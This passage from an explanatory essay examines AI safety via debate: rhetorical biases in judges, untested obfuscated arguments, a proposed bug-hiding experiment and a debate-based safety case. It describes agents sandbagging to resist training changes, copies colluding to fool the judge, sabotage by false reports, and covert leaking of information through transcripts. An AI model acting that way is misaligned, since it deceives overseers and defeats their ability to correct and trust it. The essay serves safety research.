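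These results complicate the plan to train with model judges, which developers want because people can't read millions of words of an agent's work for every training example. If debate helps people more reliably than it helps models, model judges give a weaker training signal than human judges would.

Rhetoric can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read a debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In some debates, one side used one of four rhetorical devices: an early claim meant to anchor the reader, a logical fallacy, professional-sounding jargon, or extra length. The evidence in the stories stayed the same. On average, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.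 The study was too small to establish the effect of any one device.

The estimate probably overstates how much rhetoric matters in an ordinary debate, because the researchers kept only debates where the device had swayed at least one model judge and moved none the other way. But training would make a similar selection, since it rewards whatever wins. An honest debater could use the same devices, so they don't necessarily favour lies, but they make the verdict depend less on the evidence, which reduces the reward for honesty.

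A judge with a particular weakness, such as mistaking 91 for a prime, errs the same way every time, so repeating the debate doesn't remove the error. A panel may help if its judges have different weaknesses, but judges who share a weakness will make the same mistake.

### The missing test for obfuscation

As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have tested whether models learn to make obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou trained models in prover-estimator debate and propose testing deep arguments with hidden flaws only after ordinary training works.

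The mathematics experiments don't test the obfuscated arguments problem. Their debates were short, and Alice didn't break her solution into subclaims for Bob to choose from. Bob could also win by solving the problem himself and pointing out that her answer was wrong, without finding the mistake in her reasoning. When he did criticise the reasoning, the judge was most convinced by his complaints about skipped steps, but an obfuscated argument has no visibly missing steps.

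*FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides some of the material for a test. It is a collection of long solutions in which people have marked the errors, so a researcher can check whether a critic found the real mistake or just guessed that there was one. But if an expert can find an error, a strong enough Bob may find it too. Researchers can therefore use the dataset to measure how well models find flaws, but not to learn what happens when nobody can find them.

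A more direct experiment could use long programs like the 1,000-line function in the discussion of prover-estimator debate. A researcher could plant one bug in each of many programs and show both debaters a failed test, so they know a bug exists. Alice would divide the program into ten blocks and defend all of them, and Bob would pick the block he thinks is faulty. If he picks correctly only about one time in ten, her argument is obfuscated for him. Repeating this during training would show whether Alice's skill at hiding the bug improves faster than Bob's skill at finding it. Even if Bob did well, the result would cover only programs, where models have seen many examples of bugs.

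### From a won debate to a safe system

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what else would have to be true for debate training to make a deployed system safe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system won't cause serious harm in a particular setting. Here the system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent with debate and continues to train it during deployment. The argument rests on four claims:

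1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent won't become much less honest during deployment.
4. The company can tolerate some errors in the agent's work.

The theorems mainly support the idea that good play leads to honesty, provided that the arguments are stable and the judge gets the last claim right. The experiments on rhetoric and emotive critiques cast doubt on whether the judge will get it right.

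The theorems don't show that an agent will become good at the game. An agent can improve only at moves it tries, so one that never seriously tries an honest argument won't learn how well honest arguments do. An agent might also avoid its best moves on purpose, to keep training from changing it. The sketch therefore requires a guarantee that the agent explores enough during training, and no debate theorem provides one.

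Developers can at least check whether the players have stopped improving. The DeepMind researchers had versions of Alice play versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Both players improved at first, then levelled off by about 40% of the way through training, with no sign of cycling through strategies. This is consistent with the players having reached an equilibrium or having got stuck before reaching one.

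The researchers also told Alice in her prompt to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as without it. This is mildly encouraging because it shows that the reward can change an agent that starts out dishonest, but the researchers point out that a prompt instruction is much easier to overcome than a goal the model acquired in earlier training.

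Every step also relies on the players competing. Two copies of a model that shared a goal could agree to fool the judge, and Bob would then stop raising real objections. DeepMind's post says that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. The team proposes starting debate training while the model is still well-behaved enough not to collude, and training it in a way that prevents collusion from developing. This makes debate less useful for a model that a developer already distrusts. A developer who wanted to monitor a deployed system with debates would have to train the model on debate beforehand.

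No debate theorem covers what happens after training. The sketch relies on continued training to keep the agent honest, which requires a judge that the agent still can't exploit. How much error the company can tolerate depends on the work. A guarantee that holds on average, like the one for prover-estimator debate, may be enough for experiments that colleagues repeat, but not for work in which a single change could disable a security system.

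An agent that is honest in the sense of these four claims can still misuse a debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that a debater can adjust its probabilities slightly, still win, and leak information about an unrelated question through the transcript.
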